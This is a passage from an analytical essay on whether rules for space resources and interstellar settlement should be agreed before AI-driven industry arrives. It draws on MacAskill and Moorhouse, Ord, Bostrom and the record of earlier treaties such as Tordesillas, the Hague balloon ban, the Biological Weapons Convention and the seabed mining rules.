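MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arise before AI can help with them. This seems wrong for the division of asteroids and stars, because space industry might take 20 to 25 years to grow large after AI can run it, so the AI advisers would be available first. Their point does apply to space-based interceptors, which the United States is already pursuing, and perhaps to the few sunlit ridges near the Moon's poles, which a handful of early missions could occupy.

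They also argue that precedents set now could last into the intelligence explosion. They expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly sixty years. The date looks optimistic, given how slowly COPUOS works. Still, the argument applies well to mining, because governments will make rules for it whatever happens with AI. Several countries already grant their companies ownership of what they extract, so waiting would leave those laws in place. No comparable decision is near for other stars, though a loosely worded rule on mining could later serve as a precedent there too.

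Treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would speed this up much. But the deadline for space rules depends on when space industry grows, which could be long after superintelligence arrives. That could leave time to negotiate even in the world that *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes, where people go from making most important decisions themselves to having superintelligence within a year or two. The Spanish and Portuguese example also suggests that two powers can reach a settlement quickly when they want to, and that the greater danger is settling in ignorance. Slow negotiation is a better argument for training experts and officials now than for settling the rules now, because training takes years and commits nobody to a particular set of rules.

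The chance to bargain before anyone knows who will win does close, although it matters more for the Solar System than for other stars.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason for early rules, one specific to space. If international law clearly forbade one country from grabbing most of the Solar System's resources, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. They would have to recognize a breach at about the same time, even if the leading country ignored the law. Even a crude rule could help with that, but only if it were agreed before one country owned most of the industry in space.

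### Agreeing only on how to decide

Governments could also agree now on how and when to decide, and leave the decision for later. *Carving up the future* favors this approach, and also favors ruling out a short list of outcomes that nearly everyone would reject, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. Governments could agree to this without first settling how many galaxies a digital mind deserves. The terms would have to be precise, though, and the proposals so far are vague.

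#### Consent for missions beyond the Solar System

MacAskill and Moorhouse's consensus rule for missions beyond the Solar System would apply from the day governments signed it, and a proposed launch would trigger its use.

Negotiators would first have to define such a mission. Five spacecraft launched since 1972, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving the Solar System, and nobody objects to them. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes two further concepts: Interstellar Probe, which would study the Sun from far away, and Breakthrough Starshot, which would use a laser to accelerate hundreds or thousands of tiny probes. A sensible ban would exempt both. A weight limit would not work, because Armstrong and Sandberg thought a self-copying payload might weigh only 30 grams. Two better tests are whether a craft can slow down at its destination and whether it can build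 anything there.

Inspectors would have to examine the payload to apply those tests, so it may be easier to watch the launchers. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light over a single day would take at least 6 trillion watts, about a third of all the power humanity uses. Nobody could hide that much power use today, but it would be a tiny fraction of the total in a Solar System full of solar collectors. Inspectors would therefore need access to the launchers before industry grew that large.

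COPUOS, the UN's space committee, is the obvious body to judge launches, but it decides by consensus, so any one of its more than one hundred members could block a launch forever or sell its consent. A two-thirds vote of the UN's members would avoid this, but states with less than a tenth of the world's people could make up that majority. A workable rule would probably require a majority of both states and population, plus the agreement of the main space powers.

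A single undetected launch could defeat the ban, because a self-copying probe can settle many places. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns that just one colony could release hostile self-copying probes against all the others.

#### Limits that start at 1% of Earth's economy

A limit that starts when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's would take effect today at about $1.15 trillion, since world output is around $115 trillion a year. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion, together roughly 0.3% of world output.

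The trigger could be met for the wrong reason. 80,000 Hours cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the private space industry could pass $1 trillion by 2040, excluding mining. If world output grows by 3% a year, that would be more than halfway to the trigger, and most of it would come from satellites that serve customers on Earth. The trigger could also fail to detect the industry it was designed for. A lunar factory that builds more factories for its owner sells nothing, so accountants would have to guess the value of its output.

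A physical measure would be harder to distort. Machines in space could count as 1% of Earth's economy when they used 1% as much power as humanity, or 200 billion watts. Generating this would take about 600 square kilometers of solar panels near Earth's orbit, which astronomers in many countries could see and measure. Astronomers would miss nuclear reactors, so their owners would have to declare them.

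If national statistical offices supplied the figures, each government would be judging its own companies. The UN or the International Monetary Fund could compile the figures, but they would depend on what their members reported. Telescope counts are a better basis for judgment because rivals can repeat them.

Even an accurate trigger gives little warning if growth is fast. Growing from 1% to 100% of the size of today's Earth economy takes fewer than seven doublings. Governments would have almost seven years to put the limits into force if each doubling took a year, but less than seven months if each took a month, and they might spend most of those months waiting for the data. The limits would also start just as it became clear which country was ahead. That country would have the strongest reason to withdraw because it would have the most to lose from the limits, and the Outer Space Treaty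 lets any member withdraw on a year's notice.

#### Triggers tied to AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose treating the automation of half of machine learning researchers' labor as the sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. They suggest settling on a sign in advance because, if each advance in AI is modest, officials may never agree that something serious is under way. Space rules could be tied to the same sign.

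It is hard to measure whether AI has automated half of researchers' labor. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their week writing code, and AI takes over all of it. AI has then automated 40% of the job as measured by last year's working hours, but none of it as measured by this year's, because the researchers now fill their week with other work. Negotiators would need a fixed list of tasks, weighted by how long researchers spent on each in some base year, and auditors would have to test whether AI could do those tasks without help.

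The AI companies, which hold most of the evidence, might exaggerate their progress to impress investors, or understate it if crossing the line would bring restrictions. Auditors with access to company records could correct for this, but the US and China are unlikely to admit each other's auditors to their laboratories. Each government would probably rely on its own intelligence agencies instead, so the two could easily disagree about whether the line had been crossed.

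Another weakness is that AI might automate half of AI research decades before there was much industry in space to restrict, which would give pressure to repeal the limits time to build. This trigger seems more useful for calling governments to a conference than for imposing a ban. A false alarm would then take up only a few weeks of diplomats' time.

### What a delay would cost

The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe.

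A signal sent a year later falls one light year behind, so the radius of the reachable region shrinks by one light year (in units that cancel out the expansion). A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the region loses 3/16.5 billion of its volume, or one part in 5.5 billion. This agrees with Ord (2020), who cites a yearly loss of "about one part in five billion" in *The precipice* as a reason not to rush. The table applies his figure to the 10 billion galaxies that MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could reach.

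| Length of delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 2 |
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 20 |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 200 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 2,000 |

Two galaxies a year is a large loss in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of the total. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, "the consideration of risk trumps the consideration of opportunity cost" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same cut would be worth a delay of about 50 million years. At that rate, a ten-year ban on interstellar missions would be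 worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by just over two in a billion.

Waiting could even increase the number of galaxies within reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, probes that brake with antimatter could reach more than five times as many galaxies as fusion-powered ones. If a century of research made antimatter braking possible, the delay would put only one galaxy in 50 million beyond settlers' reach.

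All this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the most widely accepted model predicts. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that these limits may not hold if it is replaced by one without acceleration. In that case, we would probably lose even less by waiting.

A much greater danger is that the ban never ends. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk of losing the reachable universe to a permanent ban is as bad as a 50-million-year delay. The rule for ending the ban therefore matters far more than how long it is meant to last. If the ban expired on a fixed date, every power would prepare to launch on that date. Negotiators could instead require a majority vote every ten years to renew the ban, so that no single country could end it early or prolong it forever.

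Bostrom's argument doesn't justify a ban on using resources inside the Solar System, at least for people who care mainly about those alive now. They would lose almost nothing from an interstellar ban, since nothing useful would return from other stars for many years, but a ban on asteroid mining or solar power from space could deprive them of cheap energy and materials. Settlements elsewhere in the Solar System, which an interstellar ban would still allow, might also survive a disaster that destroyed civilization on Earth. If that disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, ten years without such a refuge would add about one percentage point of risk, which is five million times the share of galaxies lost over the same period.

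### If only some countries obey

80,000 Hours doubts that long delays are feasible, because they need agreement among many governments and companies with money and security at stake. If only the more cautious ones paused, the result could be worse than no pause, since the least cautious would take the lead.

This is a serious problem for limits on industry in the Solar System. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argued that a one-year gap in starting self-copying industry would be decisive, and compared waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage unless growth is extremely fast. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 19 times larger in a century, and an industry would have to double every twelve weeks to grow that much in a year. If industry doubled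 once a year, the country that waited would have half as much of it as its rival, though few governments would accept even that on trust.

Cheating on a pause on Solar System industry would be hard to hide at first, because few countries can launch heavy rockets and launches are easy to see. Counting launches would reveal much less once a factory in space could make its own machines. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty already opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but it doesn't cover stations in open space, where most solar collectors would be. A pause would need wider inspection rights and a clause releasing every country as soon as one was caught breaking it.

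A country would give up much less by obeying an interstellar ban. It would lose no income, and could still send faster probes to distant galaxies if a rival cheated. Its main risk would be losing the nearest stars.

Ending a ban on interstellar probes could be more dangerous than the ban itself. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* criticized plans that freeze AI but let chip production continue, because the extra chips would make progress far more abrupt when the freeze ended. A ban on probes has the same weakness if countries keep building launchers and solar collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could all launch within six hours using the Sun's entire output. To prevent a rush to launch when the ban ends, the agreement would have to cover interstellar launchers as well as probes.

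### Settlers who want to be left alone

Some people want to settle space to escape government, so they would object to a treaty drawn up on Earth. 80,000 Hours replies that the most prosperous societies on Earth have all had binding rules, and that shared rules for the first steps into space are compatible with independence later. This reply is fair but limited, because settlers in another galaxy would live under rules written before they existed, unlike those societies, which mostly made their own.

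In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought takes the libertarian vision seriously but rejects it because one colony could do great harm to the rest. Besides joining a wasteful race to expand, a colony could create suffering on an enormous scale. If physics allows, it might also set off a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. With enough colonies, a tiny risk from each adds up. If a billion star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting such a process, the chance that at least one would is 63%.

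Forethought proposes putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe. It would enforce a short universal code, stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman, and otherwise leave settlers to govern themselves. Forethought lists several dangers. A bad code could last indefinitely, and if every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could affect every colony at once. Using many designs would limit the damage from any one bug, but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. A libertarian could add that the most frightening example, the destruction of everything within reach, may be physically impossible.

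The authors say they would probably oppose their own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can give such guarantees today, which is a good reason not to write the code now. They suggest that probes might have to wait until people have thought the code through. A libertarian could accept the wait and still reject the nightwatchman, as long as the ban could end without one.

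## How have treaties made before a technology existed fared?

Governments have several times made rules for places they could not yet use and weapons they did not yet have. 80,000 Hours thinks arms control may be easier before anyone has built or tested the weapon. Governments do seem more willing to sign treaties then, but it is less clear that they still comply once they have a good reason not to.

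Most early treaties don't show whether early rules can bind, because a ban on something nobody wants will hold however badly it is worded. Whether a rule held is useful evidence only if governments agreed to it before the capability existed, and the capability then arrived and became tempting.

| Rule | Agreed before the capability? | Did breaking it become tempting? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
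| Treaty of Tordesillas (1494) | Partly: ships could cross the Atlantic, but most of the land was out of reach | Yes | For some decades between Spain and Portugal, never against other countries |
| Hague ban on bombing from balloons and similar craft (1899) | Yes, apart from a few crude attempts | Yes | No: it expired, and most major powers did not renew it |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) and its mining ban (1991) | Yes, for mining | No | Yes |
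| Outer Space Treaty: no territorial claims (1967) | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty: no nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Nearly: both superpowers had warheads and satellites | Not for decades, perhaps now | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Only for genetically engineered germs | Yes | No: the Soviet Union broke it |
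| Moon Agreement (1979) | Yes | Not yet | It has never bound a major space power |
| Deep-seabed mining rules (1982, revised 1994) | Yes, for commercial mining | Yes, in the 2020s | Among members so far, but the United States is going around them |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Not quite: prototypes existed | Somewhat | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |

Some of the best records in the table are weak evidence that early treaties restrain states, because the states had little to gain by breaking them. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but navies would rather put them in submarines, which can move and hide. Mining is banned in Antarctica, where it would cost far more than elsewhere. After American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, Congress declared by law that this was not a claim of sovereignty, but the United States would have gained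 nothing from owning lunar ground.

The ban on territorial claims came closest to a real test in 1976, over the orbit in which a satellite stays above one spot on the equator. In the Bogotá Declaration, Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries claimed the stretches of this orbit above their own territory. Other governments rejected the claims, and they never took effect. But the claimants couldn't keep anyone else's satellites out, so we still don't know whether the rule would restrain a country that could.

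Spain and Portugal had plenty of reasons to break the Treaty of Tordesillas, but they mostly respected its dividing line while their settlements were far apart. After Magellan's expedition crossed the Pacific, they quarreled over the Spice Islands, and in 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim. Spain later colonized the Philippines and Portuguese settlers spread deep into South America, both in violation of the agreed lines. In 1750 the two crowns replaced the South American line with borders that largely followed actual settlement. France, England and the Netherlands had never accepted the division and founded colonies where they could.

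Optimists' best example is the laser protocol, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both built prototypes, but no use in war has been confirmed since the ban. However, armies gave up little, because they kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors.

### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, four years before the first airplane flight, delegates at the Hague Peace Conference banned dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The few balloon bombs that armies had tried were very inaccurate.

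The original draft made the ban permanent. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. He argued that weapons dropped from the balloons of the day would hit bystanders as easily as soldiers, but that later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars. He did not want to give up such aircraft before anyone knew what they could do.

The ban expired on schedule. When the powers met again in 1907, airships and airplanes were flying, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign the renewal. Italy and Germany were therefore no longer bound by the ban when an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an airplane over Libya in 1911 and German airships bombed London in 1915.

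This counts against early rules, but less than it first appears, since governments had committed to only five years. It suggests that a government asked to renounce an unknown technology may insist on a way to end its commitment, and use it once the technology works. The temporary bans that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose for space could likewise expire just as breaking them became worthwhile.

### Weapons made from germs

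Armies had possessed biological weapons for decades before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so it was mostly ordinary disarmament. But it also covered weapons made by genetic engineering, which scientists were only just learning to do when the convention opened for signature. It bans germs of any origin if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification. 80,000 Hours suggests that early arms control may work better if it focuses on intent rather than on specific capabilities. The convention did this, and its wording still applies after fifty years of new biology.

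The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the convention, and it broke the ban. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed germ weapons, including antibiotic-resistant strains. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

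The convention gave other members no right to inspect Soviet laboratories. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss hidden programs while exposing biodefense research and companies' trade secrets.

A ban based on intent, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, is easy to write but hard to verify, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A ban on "hostile" probes or "military" factories in space would have the same flaw. A ban's strength also depends on who wants to break it. The United States gave up little by complying with the convention, since it had already ended its own biological weapons program in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little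 added use for germs.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The ban came slightly before the capability. The United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometers up in 1962, which disabled several satellites, but nobody had yet put a warhead into orbit.

Few generals wanted to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain, while a missile in a silo is ready at any moment. In 1969 the Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could send a warhead along an orbital path and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. American officials had already said that such a weapon would not break the treaty. The Soviet Union retired the missile in 1983.

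Satellites have since become the more attractive target. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that Moscow has invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep its nuclear deterrent credible, and treats destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war. Shooting satellites down one by one would not work against a network of thousands, but one nuclear explosion could disable most of them. Fakti.bg's *Intelligence services* (2026) quotes the head of US Space Command, who expects such an explosion to disable about a third of satellites in low orbit within hours to days and the rest over the following months. If the United States puts missile interceptors in orbit, Russia will have even more reason to want a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

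American officials have said since 2024 that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. In November 2026, three German news organizations reported that Western intelligence services thought it could be launched by the end of the year. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), the news organizations reported that Russia had built the satellite, called Sputnik-S, and stored it near Moscow for several years. It seems to be an operational version of Kosmos-2553, a satellite for studying the effects of radiation.

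Russia denies all this, and the evidence is not public. In *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, said he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. IBTimes UK's *NATO Pledges To Defend Space* notes that the German investigation relied on unnamed security sources, and that its 60-day period was counted from a warning in early November rather than from a known launch date.

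Even after a launch, other countries might not be able to tell whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. Military Times' *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026) describes war games in which former American officials faced a suspected Russian bomb in orbit. They found that the United States could not reliably confirm what the satellite carried and that the risk of escalating too soon was high. Inspectors could check a satellite before launch, but the Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to do so.

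The ban still seems to have some force. Russia denies the plan rather than defending it, and President Putin said in 2024 that his country was "categorically against" nuclear weapons in space. But Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban that year. If Sputnik-S flies with a warhead, the rule will have held for nearly sixty years while bombs in orbit had little use, then failed soon after they became useful. If Russia really has the satellite and never launches it, Article IV may become the best evidence that an early rule can restrain a great power. However, fear of retaliation or of losing its own satellites could explain Russia's restraint just as well.

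### Mining the deep seabed

The seabed beyond national waters is the closest parallel to the Moon. No country owns it, and companies want its metals. Lumps called nodules, containing nickel, cobalt and manganese, cover large areas of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that this wealth should belong to all humanity. In the 1970s, many people expected companies to be mining the nodules soon. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted Pardo's idea in 1982, using the same phrase as the Moon Agreement, "common heritage of mankind".

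Under the 1982 terms, each mining company that applied would have to offer two sites of equal value and leave one for the new International Seabed Authority. Companies might also have to sell their technology to the Authority's mining arm, and a production limit would protect mines on land. President Reagan refused to sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and most other industrial countries signed without ratifying.

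Low metal prices then kept mining unprofitable, which gave diplomats time to renegotiate while little money was at stake. In 1994 they dropped the production limit and the compulsory sales of technology, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then ratified the convention, but the US Senate has never voted on it.

The International Seabed Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause giving the Authority two years to complete the rules. The deadline passed in 2023 without an agreement.

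The Metals Company then turned to American law. In 1980, while the convention was still under negotiation, Congress had passed an interim law that let Americans apply for seabed mining rights in international waters. The law remained in force because the United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits, and The Metals Company soon applied through an American subsidiary.

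Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, counted about a dozen new applications from at least seven companies. In the main mining zone, the areas companies have sought or already hold under American law total about half the area the Authority has assigned. Some of these areas overlap with sites the Authority has promised to other companies or set aside for developing countries.

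The US government holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other countries' interests. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. Conservation groups are suing over the certification of an exploration application from The Metals Company, though certification does not itself grant a license. In November 2026 the company expected a decision by mid-December on an application that also covers commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

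Nobody has begun commercial mining, so the international rules have not yet failed outright. Alberts and Alegría know of no other country that accepts applications on its own authority, which suggests that the convention still restrains its members. But it has not restrained the United States, the most powerful country outside it, whose interim law became a lasting alternative. The 2015 American law on space resources could have the same effect. If governments negotiate a treaty on lunar mining and the United States stays out, American companies will already have a law to work under.

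The 1994 revision is evidence for acting early, because industrial countries got better terms and poor countries gave up income that nobody was yet earning. It also suggests that advocates should ask for less at the start. The Moon Agreement was never revised in this way. American campaigners for space settlement lobbied hard against it, and the Senate never took it up. Saudi Arabia withdrew after joining the Artemis Accords, and the agreement now has 17 members.

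### Why some rules lasted

The rules that lasted mostly banned things of low value to the countries able to do them. Low value can also make up for poor monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show this in a model of two countries, one of which might secretly build a banned weapon. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds in a given period, *k* the cost of trying, and *G* what it would gain by having the weapon, compared with its position after the deal collapsed. Let *S* be the most that the deal could give it beyond that position, and τ the chance that its rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the country can be persuaded to comply if

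[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what the country can expect to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the weapon appears or the rival detects the attempt. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose λ is 10%, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. If the weapon is worth 20, the country complies even with no monitoring. If the weapon is worth 50, the rival needs at least a 33% chance of catching the country cheating, and if it is worth 100, at least an 89% chance.

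Better inspections could provide those odds, but they also reveal other secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996. It feared that visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces would help the United States overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in shipyards, but not aircraft, which would have required factory inspections. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its defenses were.

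Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without learning secret designs. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of mobile missiles after American officials found a way to monitor the exit of a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. A similar sensor might detect a nuclear warhead in a satellite awaiting launch, though both governments would have to trust it.

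The Antarctic Treaty suggests that early agreement helps more with inspections than with prohibitions. In 1959, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other's observers access to all their Antarctic stations at any time, when neither had much to hide there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly opens installations on the Moon to visitors but gives no right to inspect satellites, probably because both superpowers already had spy satellites in orbit. If so, governments should agree on inspection rights for lunar and asteroid factories before those factories contain anything secret. Such an agreement would be useful even if all the other rules changed later.

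Large objects are also easier to spot. Battleships were easy to detect because they took years to build and looked unlike any civilian ship. Large solar arrays in space would be as easy to detect, but a small warhead or a self-copying payload would not.

When civilian and military versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, governments can ban both. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, at a high cost to their economies. A ban on all powerful interstellar launchers would likewise be easier to check than a ban on military ones alone, and today it would cost almost nothing.

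Catching a cheat does not guarantee punishment. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the deal ends when one side is caught, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A country can also leave a treaty legally, as Japan did when it gave notice and built more battleships, even though everyone could count them.

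Capable countries have often avoided a treaty's limits without breaking a promise, because they never joined. France and England ignored Tordesillas, five great powers stayed out of the second Hague ban, and the United States is now licensing seabed mining outside the international rules. A space treaty without the United States or China would likewise leave the country most likely to move first unconstrained, however many small countries signed. But membership does not guarantee compliance, since the Soviet Union joined the ban on germ weapons and then violated it.

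Provisions for revising treaties have a more mixed record. Revision helped save the seabed rules in 1994. It also helped in Antarctica, where governments agreed in 1988 to allow regulated mining, then replaced that agreement with a ban in 1991 after France and Australia objected. The ban has no expiry date, but members can amend it by unanimous consent at any time, or by an easier procedure from 2048. This seems a better model for interstellar missions than the five-year ban of 1899, because the restriction can't end without members' agreement.

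The Biological Weapons Convention has had regular review conferences since 1980 but still has no inspectors, and nobody has amended the Outer Space Treaty. Tepper (2019), in *The Big Bang of Space Governance*, finds that space rule-making flourished from the late 1950s to the mid-1970s and then largely stalled, leaving debris, weapons and mining without adequate rules. He attributes this to the main institutions becoming less able to make rules, and recommends separate forums for separate problems. That might let an agreement on inspections go ahead without waiting for one on who owns asteroids.

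### How little ten cases can prove

On a strict reading, only the bans on aerial bombing and engineered germs came before the capability, were seriously tempting to break, and have a known outcome. Both failed, but if early rules held half the time, there would still be a one in four chance of both failing. The less clear cases add a partial success at Tordesillas, an apparent success with lasers, and two ongoing disputes. Any success rate for early treaties therefore depends mostly on how these cases are classified.

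The list also leaves out negotiations that failed. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, so there was no treaty to list. Governments are also more likely to sign rules they expect to be easy to keep. For both reasons, a list of treaties makes early agreement look easier and more reliable than it is.

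The temptation test creates a bias in the other direction. If the ban on Antarctic mining discouraged companies from developing equipment for the ice, the ban is part of the reason mining never became tempting. The table treats this case as no evidence, although it could be the best result a treaty can have. The same could be true of the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. To establish this, historians would need to show that governments or companies considered the investment and dropped it because of the treaty.

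Diplomats also had time to adjust most of these rules. They had twelve years between the seabed convention and its revision, and more than thirty after that before anyone came close to commercial mining. A fast-growing space industry might not leave them that long. The countries that broke or avoided these rules also still had powerful rivals, so none of the ten cases tests a rule against a country that had outgrown all the others.

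## Could early rules bind actors made powerful by AI?

The main argument against early rules is that a government keeps a treaty only as long as breaking it would do the government more harm than good. Most of that harm comes from other governments, which can retaliate or stop cooperating. AI could increase the benefit of breaking the treaty by making the resources of space usable, and it could make one government so strong that the others can no longer punish it. The treaty would then fail just when weaker countries needed it, after years of seeming to work because nobody wanted to break it. This argument does not depend on how anyone interprets the historical record.

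Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains how it can start a war that both sides would rather avoid. A rising power may sincerely promise to treat its neighbors well once it is strong, but by then it will have little reason to keep the promise. The neighbors know this, so they may attack while they can still win. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts of power. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can make enough concessions to keep the peace. An industrial explosion in one country would be an extremely large and rapid shift.

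### When breaking the rule pays

Let *g* be what a country would gain by breaking a rule, *q* the chance that others would act against it, and *c* the cost they would impose if they did. A self-interested country complies if

*g* ≤ *q* × *c*

Suppose the resources of the Solar System are worth 100, and a treaty gives the leading country half. If the leader breaks the treaty, it takes a share of the resources equal to its share of world power. The other countries have an 80% chance of acting together, and if they do, the leader loses an amount equal to their combined share of power.

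| Leader's share of world power | Gain from breaking the treaty | Expected penalty | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| 60% | 10 | 32 | Yes |
| 70% | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| 80% | 30 | 16 | No |
| 95% | 45 | 4 | No |

The leader complies until it has about 72% of world power. That threshold depends on invented numbers, but as the leader gets stronger, the gain from breaking the rules rises and the penalty falls, so there will usually be a point at which it stops complying.

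The leader may not have to break the law, because it can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. A year's warning would be useful to the others if the leader's industry doubled annually, but not if it doubled monthly.

Nuclear weapons complicate the example, because a country with 5% of world power could still destroy the leader's cities. How much this deters the leader depends on how it values resources. If value is proportional to the share of resources, the leader would accept up to a 47% chance of losing everything to raise its share from 50% to 95%. If each doubling above humanity's present energy use is worth the same, a 2% chance would be enough to deter it. A weaker country with nuclear weapons might therefore protect a treaty long after falling behind economically, but only if the leader believed that country would risk nuclear war over asteroids and had no working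 missile defense.

Diminishing returns don't help deter a leader if the only penalty is a loss of resources. A leader that takes 95 and then loses 4 has 91, which is better than 50 however steeply returns diminish.

Supporters of early rules can fairly ask where the leader's 95% came from. If it came from AI and factories on Earth, no rule about space would have slowed the leader down, and the skeptics are right. If most of it came from space, the leader had to break the rule early, while others could still punish it, to become strong enough to ignore them later. In a 1996 conference paper on bargaining over things that themselves bring power, such as territory, Fearon found that the stronger side may be able to take what it wants in small steps, each too small to be worth a war. A space rule would need a definite line, such as a limit on mass or power, so that other countries could tell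 when the leader had crossed it.

### Acting while they still can

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a clear rule would help other countries step in while they still could. This would raise *q*, the chance of joint action. If vague wording cut that chance from 80% to 40%, the leader would break the treaty once it had 64% of world power instead of 72%. Even if punishment were certain, the threshold would rise only to 75%. A clear rule therefore delays the breach, and could prevent it only if the delay gave other countries time to catch up.

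Other governments might have little time to respond if the leader breaks the rules. If the leader starts with half of world power and doubles its power every year while everyone else's stays the same, its share passes 72% in less than 17 months. If its power doubles every month, that takes six weeks. Other governments would have to notice the breach and act within that time. They could agree in advance on sanctions, such as cutting off the chips and spare parts that a young space industry would still need from Earth. But each government would rather have another one bear the cost, and the leader could offer its main suppliers a share of the profits.

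MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an early leader to exploit unclear law. It might build huge solar farms in space or on the high seas, where they would be hard to challenge even if their legality was doubtful. A rule against claiming territory does little to prevent this, so negotiators would need to cover long-term occupation too.

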